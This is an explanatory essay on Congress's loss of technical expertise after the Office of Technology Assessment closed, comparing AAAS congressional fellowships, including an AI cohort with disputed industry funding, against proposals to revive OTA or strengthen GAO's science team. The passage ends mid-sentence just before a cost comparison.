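# AAAS Congressional Fellows and Congress's Technical-Expertise Gap since the Office of Technology Assessment

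## What the Office of Technology Assessment did and what its closure left

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a small agency that studied new technologies for the committees of the United States Congress. Congress authorized it in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995. No separate agency has replaced it. Congress has since relied partly on scientists and engineers who spend a year on a congressional staff, chiefly through fellowships that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, and its partner societies have offered since 1973. Any comparison of OTA with the fellowships starts from Congress's expertise gap, the difference between the technical knowledge Congress needs for its work and the independent knowledge it has on hand.

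### Who advises Congress

Few members of Congress have technical training, and they take advice from several places:

- Personal office staff work for one member. They handle legislation, the press and constituents' problems, usually across many subjects at once.
- Committee staff work for one party's side of a committee, the body that holds hearings and drafts bills in a given field.
- The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, answers members' questions and writes policy reports for them, mostly from work that others have already published. It had 609 employees in 2015.
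- The Government Accountability Office (GAO), until 2004 the General Accounting Office, audits federal programs and evaluates how well they work. It had about 3,170 employees in 2020.
- The National Academies are nonprofit bodies outside the government, the oldest of which Congress chartered in 1863. They bring experts together to agree on a recommendation, for federal agencies or for Congress when it pays for a study.

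Members' closest aides are rarely scientists and rarely stay long. Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, report in *Building Science and Technology Expertise in Congress* (2023) that 2% of congressional staff have doctorates. Goldschmidt's *State of the Congress* (2017) found that median tenure was four years or less in every committee and personal office post. CRS and GAO have more specialists, and the law requires them to be nonpartisan. Staff seem to value that, since in research that Kornberg and Kinsella cite, even the most ideological staffers trusted Congress's own agencies twice as much as outside groups on their own side.

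### Why Congress wanted its own office

In the 1960s most of the government's scientific advisers answered to the president. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees too often depended on testimony from the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend the money. In 1972 Representative Chuck Mosher told the House that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies' experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

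The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 gave the new office the job of providing "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. It did this through technology assessments, which were structured studies of what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy options. A committee chair could request an assessment independently or on behalf of the senior minority member or a majority of the committee. The office's governing board could also start one, as could the director after consulting the board, but an ordinary member of Congress could not request one alone.

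Twelve legislators sat on OTA's board, three from each party in each chamber. The director was a nonvoting member. An advisory council made up of ten outside experts and the heads of GAO and CRS could review the office's work when the board asked.

The office did not earn trust immediately. Erica Goldman's *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes a difficult period around 1977, when the founding director resigned, the board's Republican vice chair quit, and a *New York Times* columnist accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the agency. Board members also had their own aides working inside it. The board then reduced its role in hiring and in choosing advisers, and John Gibbons, director from 1979, worked to keep the office out of party fights.

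### One assessment, from request to report

The office's work on missile defense shows how its method worked and where it was vulnerable. In March 1983 President Reagan called for research into defenses that could stop nuclear missiles in flight. The program became the Strategic Defense Initiative, widely known as "Star Wars". OTA published a background paper in April 1984, which caused a famous quarrel, and a full assessment in September 1985. Only the assessment went through every step of that method.

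The Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) began with requests from the House Armed Services Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The office's board approved the study on March 22, 1984, and the office then put together a 21-person advisory panel. The panel included managers from Lockheed, Rockwell and Martin Marietta, physicists from the weapons laboratories, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a retired admiral from the American Committee on East-West Accord, and former defense secretary Robert McNamara. The panelists had very different stakes in the subject, and the office asked them to criticize the work as it went along, not to agree. A small project staff wrote the report with a few contractors and held a workshop on Soviet military doctrine, and the office alone took responsibility for the text.

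OTA regularly sought outside review of its work. Peter Blair, a former assistant director, counts this among the office's strengths in *How to Assess the Future's Technologies*, a Statecraft interview about the agency's history. He also says OTA stopped making policy recommendations after its first assessment.

The missile-defense report kept to that rule. Its stated aim was to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate. It set out what supporters and skeptics each believed about Soviet intentions, arms control and whether the weapons could work. One chapter described alternative research programs that Congress might fund. The appendices excerpted statements by administration officials and listed articles by the program's critics. The staff still drew conclusions, for instance that protecting the whole US population against a determined Soviet attack did not appear to be a goal of the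 program, although some listeners had taken the president's speech to mean that it was.

The background paper *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space* (Carter, 1984) assessed lasers, particle beams and other weapons meant to hit missiles just after launch. Ashton Carter, who later became secretary of defense, wrote it alone under contract. According to Blair, the paper concluded that the system would not work, at least in the form then envisioned. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, but OTA declined.

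The same year, the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment* charged that at least one OTA division had put discrediting the program ahead of balanced analysis, and that Carter had disclosed highly sensitive information. Carter had written that the important physics was well known and that an unclassified account could be fully adequate. Gibbons had three outside analysts review the paper. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it, though the Heritage critics thought all three had been unsympathetic to missile defense from the start. The critics also pointed out that background papers did not need the board's approval. This was a real weakness, because the evenly split board was the office's best answer to a charge of bias, and it had never approved Carter's paper.

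### Output, staff and cost

OTA produced about 750 publications, but these included background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings, so the number of full assessments was much smaller. Some of OTA's most useful help came after it had published a report. Blair recalls that when Congress was rewriting the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s, both sides of the committees asked OTA's staff to model how particular provisions would affect a given state.

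The first assessments relied heavily on contractors, whose drafts were too technical for congressional readers. The permanent staff gradually took over the writing. They also condensed each report into a one-page summary, known in the office as "Senator-sized."

From fiscal 1985 to fiscal 1995, the law capped the office's staff at 143 employees. Budget documents from the early 1990s give higher numbers, up to 210, probably because they began to count contractors. The last full-year budget was about $22 million. Congress took some of it back, leaving $21.3 million, which the Congressional Research Service converts to $33.4 million in 2019 dollars. The budget was roughly 1% of what Congress spent on itself and its agencies.

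### The case for closing it, and the replies

Republicans won both chambers in the 1994 elections after promising to shrink the government, including Congress. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of Congress's own budget, called the elimination of OTA "legislative rightsizing". His main argument was that OTA was redundant. He said CRS had a science division, GAO had scientific staff, and Congress could get whatever it still needed from them, the National Academies and private contractors. He did not criticize OTA's work, and said its "good, solid professionals" could do the same job elsewhere.

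The complaint predated the new majority. In 1979, Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat, told the office that colleagues kept asking him why it existed when other agencies did similar studies.

Senator Daniel Inouye replied in 1995 that GAO employed auditors and accountants, that CRS was busy answering members' requests, and that both were likely to face cuts. Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican who had served on OTA's board since 1987, said that 58% of OTA's staff held doctorates, compared with 4% at GAO, and that GAO drew on OTA's work for the technical parts of its own studies (reprinted in Duffany, 2025, *Bring back the OTA*). Jon Peha, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon, later made a similar point about the National Academies. He said their committees produce a consensus on what Congress should do, while many members would rather see the options and decide for themselves.

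Even the office's supporters complained that it was slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, said in 2001 that too many reports had arrived well after the decisions they were meant to inform. Participants in a 2018 Georgetown workshop put the usual time at 18 months or more, and the missile-defense assessment took about that long. Defenders answered that staff gave briefings, testimony and short memoranda while the long studies were under way, and that many of the reports stayed useful for years. Still, even a good report could not help a committee that had to vote before the report was finished.

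OTA's critics and defenders disagreed sharply about whether it was biased. Newt Gingrich, Speaker of the House from 1995, described OTA as a staff-driven bureaucracy made up largely of liberal Democrats. Senator Jesse Helms had said in 1988 that its missile-defense work was "both pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist who served in the House, thought the analysts had simply reported that the missile-defense technology would not work as claimed. Peha suggested that neither side need have acted in bad faith, because one party had dominated Congress for nearly all of OTA's existence and the minority had reason to be suspicious of any agency that served the majority's committee chairs.

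Gingrich also argued that members could get advice directly from scientists. This objection is the most relevant to the fellowships. Blair replies that Congress has always had enough opinions from scientists. He once told a congressman that it lacks a "house inspector", someone independent who checks the quality of the competing advice and relates it to the decision at hand.

Cost mattered less in the debate than the politics of the time might suggest. Representative Amo Houghton proposed moving most of OTA's money and analysts to CRS, which his supporter Henry Hyde said would have cut the budget from $22 million to $15 million. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that the two agencies worked so differently that a merger would "substantially harm" CRS, and the transfer never became law. On July 27, 1995, House and Senate negotiators agreed on a spending bill with no money to keep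 OTA running, as Sternberg reported in *Congressional Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters*. Congress gave the office $3.6 million to shut down.

People still dispute how much "Star Wars" contributed to OTA's closure. Granger Morgan, an engineer who once worked at OTA, told Duffany that such highly visible work helped get the office into trouble. Blair thinks other causes mattered more, because abolishing a whole agency made a good symbol and the many new members barely knew what OTA was. The timing supports Blair's view, since Carter's paper came out eleven years before the vote. So does Packard's case against the office, which he based on duplication.

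Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so the office still exists in law. Reviving it would take an appropriation and new appointments to the board and the advisory council.

### What was left

Packard's prediction that other agencies would pick up the work was mostly wrong at first. Congress turned to the National Academies more often for a while, then only about as often as before. GAO did not set up a technology center until 2000, and it issued its first technology assessment, on biometrics for border security, in 2002. By 2019, when it created a dedicated science and technology team, it had published 16 assessments.

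Inouye was also right about the cuts. According to Goldschmidt's figures, staff fell by 29% at CRS, 41% at GAO and half on House committees between 1985 and the mid-2010s. Much of the drop came in the same few years as OTA's closure.

Kornberg and Kinsella illustrate the harm from Congress's lack of technical expertise with a "virtual fence" on the border. From 2005 to 2011, Congress spent nearly $1 billion on sensors, radars and cameras that Boeing had not tested adequately and that did not work properly. The case is suggestive, but there were signs of trouble by 2007, and nobody in Congress appears to have raised them. Inattention may explain that just as well as a lack of technical knowledge does.

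The figure advocates quote most often comes from a 2016 survey by the Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional offices. The foundation asked senior staff about access to "high-quality, nonpartisan, policy expertise within the legislative branch". Of those who answered, 81% called it very important and 24% were very satisfied with what they had. The foundation had written to more than 1,900 people in members' personal offices and used 184 responses, a rate of 9.5%. Only about 130 people answered this question, and Goldschmidt herself warns against generalizing from them. The question covered policy expertise of every kind and did not mention science or technology separately.

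The full answers are also less negative than the two headline figures suggest. Another 44% of senior staff were somewhat satisfied, and only 19% were dissatisfied to any degree. By contrast, 62% were dissatisfied with the time and resources members had to understand and deliberate policy, which suggests that senior staff felt a shortage of time much more than a shortage of experts.

In newer surveys, the share of very satisfied staff rose from 12% in early 2022 to 32% in late 2023, according to The Fulcrum's *Staffers say Congress needs improvement and more bipartisanship*. The two surveys used different kinds of samples, however. The 2022 figure comes from 128 hand-picked "exemplars", as *State of the Congress 2022* (Goldschmidt, 2022) explains. The 2023 figure comes from 138 volunteers, 5% of those invited. *State of the Congress 2024* (Goldschmidt, 2024) gives a House committee on modernizing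 Congress much of the credit for the apparent rise.

The foundation also left neutral and "don't know" answers out of the 2023 percentages. Excluding them from the 2016 results raises the 24% to about 28%. The difference between 28% and 32% could easily be due to chance in groups this small, so the surveys are not firm evidence that access to expertise was better in 2023 than in 2016.

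## The case for fellows as a substitute, and its limits

Scientists were already working in congressional offices when OTA closed. AAAS and several partner societies had sent the first seven fellows in 1973. Pennisi reports in *Science Fellows Lend Expertise While Learning Politics* that one of the seven, the biochemist Jessica Tuchman Mathews, said their arrival more than doubled the number of PhDs working in Congress, which would mean there had been at most six before.

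### How the fellowship works

Most AAAS congressional fellows have a doctorate in science, although engineers can qualify with a master's degree and long experience. They belong to a larger AAAS program that also places people in executive agencies. AAAS pays for some of the congressional fellows, and partner societies choose and pay for others. The American Geophysical Union (AGU) has run its own fellowship since 1977. Former fellows and members who have worked in policy choose the winner, according to AGU's *Review Process*, and candidates need no policy experience. The American Physical Society asks for a PhD in physics or a related field, or a master's degree and three years of relevant work, according to Cooper's *Now Open* (2025). AGU gives its fellow a monthly stipend, moving and travel money, and reimbursement for health coverage, and the congressional office pays nothing.

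The fellowship year starts in Washington with a two-week orientation on how Congress makes laws, the issues before it and the agencies it deals with. Fellows then interview with members' offices and committees, and AGU describes the last step as accepting an offer. Because AAAS does not assign fellows to offices, fellows and offices have a good chance of a match they like, but nobody sends fellows where Congress most needs them.

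Fellows do the same work as permanent staff. AGU's fellows have helped prepare major parts of bills and briefed members for floor debates, but they have also written press releases, answered constituents' mail and met lobbyists. AGU tells candidates that only some of the work may relate directly to their training, so a fellowship year provides much less than a year of technical analysis.

AAAS's *Applicant Agreements & Signature*, the terms for people applying to start in 2023, mainly requires fellows to answer to the host office and follow its ethics rules. Fellows may not give special consideration to anyone who contributes to their pay, including AAAS. Those who come from a company must resign, because AAAS does not allow temporary leave from a private employer. Fellows need permission before publishing anything about their work in the office.

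### Thirty-eight people

The congressional program has barely grown in twenty years. Albert Teich, then AAAS's director of science and policy programs, counted about 35 fellows in Congress in testimony published in the House Committee on Science's *Scientific and Technical Advice for the U.S. Congress* (2006). The committee's chairman, Sherwood Boehlert, told him to "expand it, if anything". The program had 38 fellows in both 2023-24 and 2025-26.

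The rest of the AAAS program shrank sharply between those two years. The 2023-24 class had 276 fellows, 237 of them in the executive branch. AAAS put the 2025-26 class at 148, with 102 in the executive branch. The share serving in Congress rose from 14% to 26%, but only because there were fewer placements elsewhere. The congressional places probably survived because private societies and foundations pay for them, while federal agencies pay for many of the others.

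Thirty-eight fellows is one for every 14 voting members of Congress. OTA's legal cap of 143 employees was almost four times as many, and its staff worked on assessments rather than answering mail. Teich put the total number of congressional staff at more than 10,000, which makes fellows less than 0.4% of the workforce. They are a larger share of staff with advanced training. If about 2% of staff have doctorates, as the Brennan Center reported, Congress has some 200 such people across all subjects, and 38 more is a substantial addition.

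### What fellows can do that an agency cannot

OTA usually needed 18 months or more for a study, while a fellow can answer a question the same afternoon. Fellows can also notice questions that nobody has thought to ask. Representative Rush Holt told the 2006 hearing that bills on many subjects have technical components that most members do not recognize. He worried least about the Science Committee, whose members know when they need help, and more about committees such as Agriculture, Appropriations and Education. A physicist on the staff of one of those committees might spot a technical issue while the bill is still a draft, but OTA would have needed someone else to notice it first and request a study.

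Holt and Teich both thought the main difficulty was too much information and no good way to judge it, and fellows may help with this too. Teich said the average staffer received 200 emails a day from advocacy groups, constituents and colleagues. Someone trained in the relevant field can tell fairly quickly which of the attached studies are worth reading, and a member is more likely to believe an aide they know than a stranger with a report. Fellows have less of an advantage outside their own field, though they still know how to read a paper.

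Members of both parties have praised the program. Boehlert told Teich it was "warmly embraced by all". Representative John Peterson, a Republican, said fellows had "played a key role on my staff", and Senator Harry Reid, a Democrat, credited his fellows with "critical contributions" on subjects from health to security. These comments are good evidence that offices like having fellows, but weaker evidence that fellows improve laws, because AAAS picked the Peterson and Reid quotations for its own testimony and neither man named a bill that a fellow had changed.

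Supporters also point to the fellows who stay. Teich said many caught "Potomac Fever" and took permanent jobs in Congress. Boehlert agreed that some did, but said most went back where they came from. He welcomed that too, because he thought scientists were poor lobbyists and returning fellows could teach them how politics works, though this helps science more than Congress.

Teich told the committee that Congress lacked adequate resources for scientific issues and that there were too few fellows to change the make-up of its staff. He did not offer the fellowships as a replacement for OTA.

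### The AI cohort

In 2023 AAAS recruited a separate group of congressional fellows, the Rapid Response Cohort, for their expertise in AI. Setting it up took about two months. More than 130 people applied, and AAAS placed six. This is the best evidence that fellowships are fast, since a typical OTA assessment would still have had well over a year to go after two months. The comparison somewhat overstates the cohort's advantage, because experts still need time to answer a question after they are hired.

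The next class, which AAAS assembled in spring 2024, included Dan Turner-Evans, a neuroscientist whose doctoral research was on solar energy. According to UC Santa Cruz, where he taught, he went to work for the majority on the Senate Appropriations subcommittee for energy and water, covering energy technology and uses of AI in the subcommittee's field. He was already concerned about how much energy it takes to train and run AI models. His background suited the post very well, and it placed him on a committee that controls spending.

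The 2025-26 cohort again had six members, this time from more than 230 candidates, according to a profile of one member, Guenevere Chen (Wood, 2025). Chen, a cybersecurity researcher at the University of Texas at San Antonio, joined Senator Amy Klobuchar's office and planned to return to her university afterwards and use what she had learned in new courses and research. If the two counts are comparable, the number of candidates rose by about three quarters between 2023 and 2025 while the number of places stayed the same. Plenty of AI experts seem willing to spend a year in Congress, but the cohort has too few places for them.

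For 2026-27, AAAS renamed the group the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI and let people apply through the regular fellowship application, according to the Vanderbilt School of Medicine's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). AAAS also invited nominations from all career stages and sectors, including industry. The cohort now looks like a standing part of the program, which should make it easier to plan for. However, applications opened in September 2025 for a fellowship year starting around September 2026, so the cohort is no longer a rapid response.

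### Who pays, and what they get

In December 2023 Politico reported that technology companies were helping to pay for the AI cohort. AAAS said Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the cohort's money, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. That is roughly the cost of two of the six fellows. Foundations, nonprofits and individual donors gave the rest. Politico noted that AAAS's other technology fellowships relied mostly on federal agencies or scientific foundations.

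AAAS replied that the funders chose neither the fellows nor the offices. Its rules are consistent with this, since fellows choose their own placements and have no obligations to donors. In 2025, however, Chen's interviewers included corporate chief technology and information officers, alongside lawyers, scientists and former fellows, which complicates the answer slightly. The executives may have had no connection with the companies that paid, but AAAS could settle the matter by publishing its interviewers' employers.

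A donor with no say over individual fellows can still influence which subjects Congress gets experts on. Congress got extra AI fellows in 2023 partly because AI companies were willing to pay for them, and no comparable industry was paying for experts on water policy, for example. AAAS's reply does not address this kind of influence, and conflict-of-interest rules for individual fellows cannot remove it.

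A similar dispute had broken out two months earlier over the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds and pays for them to spend a year or two in Congress, a federal agency or a think tank. Its early funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker linked to effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Critics said Open Philanthropy cared too much about distant dangers and too little about harm that AI was already doing. Fortune (2023) reported that many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest, and that a 1970 law on exchanges of government personnel made the arrangement legal.

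Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, answered the critics in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he had run the project independently from the start, that fellows and host offices set their own agenda, and that Horizon refused money from anyone who wanted a particular policy in return. Open Philanthropy had provided almost $3 million for the first class, but he expected it to become one of several funders.

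That had not happened by the end of 2023, at least financially. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Good Ventures, which belongs to the couple who fund Open Philanthropy, gave Horizon $11.8 million that year. Horizon had spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organization, so the gift could have covered more than four years at that rate. A group in that position can still be honest about its independence, but it would be in serious trouble if the donor left.

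Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" to write rules for itself. That criticism fits AAAS's corporate-funded fellows better than Horizon's, whose main backers were more worried about AI than interested in selling it. His broader view, that fellows should not work on policies in which their funders have an interest, applies to both groups because their funders have an interest in almost any AI bill.

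The Examiner's main example was Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists favor tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, was one of the companies that paid for the AAAS cohort. The two fellowships therefore had donors with opposing interests in the same legislation. That gives Congress as a whole some protection against donor influence, but it doesn't protect an office that has only one fellow.

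Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether its fellow had helped shape the bill. Critics could attack OTA's published papers line by line, but a fellow's advice mostly stays inside the office, so outsiders will usually have trouble learning what the fellow contributed. This makes it about as hard to rule out bias in the fellow's advice as to prove it.

Congress could end the argument by paying for the fellows itself. Most Horizon fellows earned a base salary of $105,000 in 2023, and at that rate 38 people would cost about $4 million a year before benefits. But Congress could then cut the program at any time, as it did with OTA. Donor funding is a worry, but it has kept the number of AAAS fellows in Congress steady.

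### One office for one year

A Congress lasts two years, and bills that have not passed by its end die. A fellow who arrives in September and leaves the following August spends the first weeks on orientation and interviews, and so works in an office for less than half of that time. When fellows leave, they take with them what they learned about the office, the bill and the people negotiating it. The next fellow may come from a different field or choose a different office.

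Permanent aides leave quickly too, so a fellow's one year is more fairly compared with perhaps three or four years than with a career. Horizon reduces the problem by allowing a second year, although some fellows spend only one of the two in government. The Examiner reported that many Horizon fellows received full-time offers from their host office or elsewhere in government, and saw this as a way for the institute's influence to last. But anyone worried about turnover would want the program to lead to such offers.

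There is little sign yet that enough fellows stay to build a body of AI specialists in members' own offices. In October, Irwin (2026) reported in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...* that no House member appeared to employ a personal aide who worked only on AI, although three AI cohorts had finished by then. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire what looked like the first such aide, but the job he advertised was itself a fellowship. Former fellows may well be working on AI in the Senate, on committees, or as one subject among several.

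Moran's plan also shows why a member might want an expert of his own. He is active on AI but does not sit on the committees that handle most major AI bills, and committee staff have most of the technical knowledge in Congress. An aide who works only for him can fill that gap. For the fellowships, the hardest objection to answer is that this aide does nothing for the other 434 voting members of the House. OTA's reports, by contrast, served both parties and had outside review. Most fellows have historically gone to individual members, and even those on committees work for one party. The job does not require anyone outside the office to check their advice.

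More fellows would help more offices, and other programs have added some. TechCongress has placed technologists in Congress since 2016, and its *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows in the 2026 class. The program had hoped for as many as 20, split evenly between the parties. An even split answers one version of the objection, since neither party gets all the help. By the Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans and six with Democrats. AAAS lets fellows and offices choose each other, so its partisan balance depends on their preferences.

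Even when fellows are split evenly between the parties, each works for one side. If a good engineer in a Republican office disagrees with a good engineer in a Democratic office, nobody has the job of comparing their opinions for members. Zwetsloot, who has good reason to defend fellowships, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that they are "not a long-term solution by themselves". He said the programs are too small and that government needs permanent in-house expertise.

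## The case for a permanent assessment body, and where it should sit

People who want a permanent body mostly like fellowships and don't propose to end them. They argue that only a publicly funded standing office can keep what it learns from year to year and work for every member of both parties. In Rep. Don Beyer's press release *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Representative Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, said he could evaluate energy technologies himself but had no such expertise in cybersecurity or in gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. A fellow has the same problem outside one field, while an office with several dozen specialists can cover many fields.

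GAO and CRS are already permanent bodies, so the debate is about whether they are enough. Some advocates want a separate office like OTA, others want GAO to do more, and a few want to add a small advisory office to connect members with the experts Congress already has.

### A separate office

On October 29, 2026, four House Democrats (Mark Takano, Don Beyer, Bill Foster and Casten) and one Republican, Jay Obernolte, introduced H.R. 10946, which would rebuild OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. According to Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*, the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and coordinate with GAO and CRS to avoid duplicate work. It would also report on trends in science and technology. Its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave for up to one year from universities, companies or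 research groups.

The two-week limit responds to the complaint that OTA was slow. The office would still do long studies, and the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* presents this combination as the office's main advantage over GAO and CRS. The argument is good because nobody can study a new technology properly in two weeks, but someone who has just spent a year on it can often answer a question the same day. A permanent office could give that answer to any member who needed it.

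Like fellows, the staff on leave would return to their regular jobs after a year, but they would work beside colleagues who stayed and for an office that served both parties. If they made up most of the staff, the office would have much the same turnover problem as the fellowships.

Takano and the same three Democrats had introduced an earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2023), which set out in detail who could ask for what:

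- Any member or committee could request an assessment. A board of legislators would review the request, and the office could give priority to the most important subjects.
- As far as practicable, the office would do as many assessments for one party's members as for the other's.
- Staff could give briefings and help with draft bills without going through the board, as long as they relied on existing research and their own expertise.
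- The office would have to publish the findings of its completed analyses.

Letting any member make a request was a big change from the 1972 law. The party-balance rule could be awkward. If Republicans sent five good requests and Democrats sent one, the office would have to reject some of the good requests or accept an imbalance. The two-week limit is also new, since the 2023 bill asked for answers "as expeditiously, effectively, and efficiently as possible" but set no deadline.

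Earlier bills to revive the OTA all failed. LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019) lists 51 Democrats and one Republican as sponsors of that year's bill, which died in committee. The 2022 version had 32 sponsors, all Democrats, and LegiScan shows that it also died in committee. LegiScan lists only 11 sponsors for the 2023 House bill, again all Democrats, though Senators Ben Ray Luján, a Democrat, and Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced a Senate version, and neither bill advanced.

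Sponsors introduced H.R. 10946 about two months before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If it has not become law by then, someone will have to reintroduce it. Democrats gained power in the November elections, which should help a bill with mostly Democratic sponsors, but an earlier version died in committee in 2022, when Democrats controlled both chambers.

Money has been a bigger obstacle to reviving OTA than legal authority, because the 1972 act is still in force. Cahlink (2019) reported in *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed* that House Democrats had proposed a $6 million appropriation for the office that year. A group of 34 members, including Takano, asked for the same amount in May 2025. Will found no funding specified in H.R. 10946, so even if the bill passed, the office would need a separate appropriation before it could hire anyone.

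### Growth inside GAO

GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA) team in January 2019 (Rivers, 2019, *GAO Seeks to Expand Science & Technology Assessment Team*). The team started with 49 people and grew to more than 100, including engineers and physical, data and biological scientists. According to GAO's *Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA)*, the team also oversees federal research programs and works to improve the use of data in audits. As a result, 100 people at STAA do less technology assessment than 100 people did at OTA.

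Even so, GAO has done much more of this work since STAA began than before, when it published 16 assessments. Orice Williams Brown, GAO's acting head, lists 44 since 2019 in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), some still under way, on subjects from fusion energy to cloud seeding. GAO also publishes two-page summaries called Science & Tech Spotlights, and in 2025 it began a series of papers on technologies that might matter later. The second paper, from April 2026, covers neural implants, general-purpose robots and ways to deal with orbital debris.

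Critics doubt that an audit agency can replace OTA, because a technology assessment may concern something that no agency runs yet. The Federation of American Scientists, which supports H.R. 10946, objects that GAO is "primarily concerned with evaluation of ongoing programs". GAO replies that STAA's assessments describe emerging technologies and offer policy options, much as OTA's did. STAA's subjects support GAO's position, since they include brain-computer interfaces and quantum information, which are well outside ordinary auditing.

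The Foundation for American Innovation's *Recommendations to Strengthen GAO's Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Program* proposes a middle course in which STAA would stay inside GAO but have its own budget line and a guarantee of research independence. A budget line would be useful even to people who prefer a separate office, because the resource table in GAO's 2027 request uses broad headings such as staff and infrastructure and doesn't show how much STAA costs or how many people it now has.

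GAO, which houses STAA, is shrinking. Its budget request would support 3,210 full-time positions, 10.2% fewer than at the end of fiscal 2024. FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures* reports that almost 200 people left after the budget fights of 2025, and that Brown told lawmakers GAO might take longer to start new work.

Those fights had little to do with science. GAO had accused the Trump administration of illegally withholding money Congress had approved, and the White House said GAO had no authority over it. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee voted 34 to 28 to cut GAO's budget by nearly half, according to Roll Call's *House appropriators approve Legislative Branch bill with GAO cuts* (2025). Tom Cole, the committee's Republican chairman, wanted to curb what he called GAO's "self-directed, liberal initiatives". Duffany (2025), in *Cuts to GAO, Library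 of Congress underscore the need*, reported that the cut could have ended technology assessment at GAO.

Congress kept GAO's budget flat instead, but the dispute resumed the next year. The House Appropriations Committee's *Legislative Branch Appropriations Bill, 2027* would give GAO $611.9 million, $200 million less than in 2026. Heller (2026) reported in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* that Senate Republicans proposed $860 million in November, the full amount GAO had requested. Temporary funding runs out on December 11.

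The best reason not to rely on GAO alone is that STAA can lose funding over an audit it had no part in. A separate office would avoid that risk but would have no large agency to protect it. OTA had no such protection, and Congress closed it in one budget cycle.

In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created, proposed writing GAO's STAA team into law. Its draft bill, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), would provide $13.4 million a year. GAO's head would choose the director after consulting the relevant committees. STAA would have to look for emerging trends, prepare short memos and briefings, and tell members at the start of each Congress which subjects it could analyze for them. It would also start its own fellowship program to train analysts. The commission was still looking for members of Congress to introduce the bill.

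The draft calls STAA a permanent part of GAO but authorizes it for only ten years, after which Congress would decide whether to renew it. Ten years is longer than any fellowship and most staff careers in Congress. OTA's history shows that legal status alone would not protect the team, so the promise of annual funding matters more, though a later Congress could end it by changing the law.

### A small advisory office

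The idea of an advisory office comes from a 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that Congress chartered to advise on how government works. Congress had asked for a study of whether it needed a separate science and technology agency. The Academy recommended strengthening GAO and CRS instead, and adding an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor to help committees recruit experts and to coordinate the work. The review came out that autumn, while Congress was still deciding whether to spend $6 million on reviving OTA. It gave opponents a respectable alternative, and the final spending law left out the money.

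The review had a sensible case, since STAA was less than a year old and Congress could see what it could do before paying for a competitor. Supporters of a separate office reply that GAO and CRS have other work that will usually come first. As the Federation of American Scientists points out, CRS has to provide quick information on every subject before Congress. It can rarely give a few people a year to study one technology. The cuts that House appropriators have proposed since 2025 give supporters another argument, that a plan that depends on a stronger GAO fails if Congress weakens GAO. Nobody could have made that argument with much confidence in 2019.

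The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology has turned the academy's idea into a second draft, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026). The adviser would serve a renewable five-year term and come from the staff of CRS or STAA, and the deputy would come from the other. Any member or committee could ask the office for an assessment or for help understanding a subject. The office would also help committees hire experts, lend them its own staff, and keep a database of fellows and fellowship openings.

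That database could help a committee that needs, say, a battery chemist by listing who is available and what they know. The two leaders' careers at CRS and STAA would also help them direct questions to the right people.

The draft is weaker on independence. The Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate would choose the adviser from six names recommended by two committees. Both officers normally belong to the majority in their chamber, and either chamber could remove the adviser by resolution. The draft has no equivalent of OTA's evenly divided board. The office would hold monthly briefings with contributions from leaders in technology industries and could accept unpaid workers. The draft would therefore need conflict-of-interest rules at least as strict as those for fellows.

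### What each would cost

Cost estimates for a new office differ widely because people have offices of very different sizes in mind. OTA's last full-year budget of $22 million would be about $45 million today. Zach Graves, a longtime advocate of better technical advice for Congress, has put the cost at nearly $100 million. The last request was for $6 million, the same amount the House bill for 2027 gives the Congressional Office for International Leadership.

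GAO's 2027 request works out at about $284,000 for each full-time position, including computers and buildings as well as pay. At that rate, the different sums would support roughly these numbers of people:

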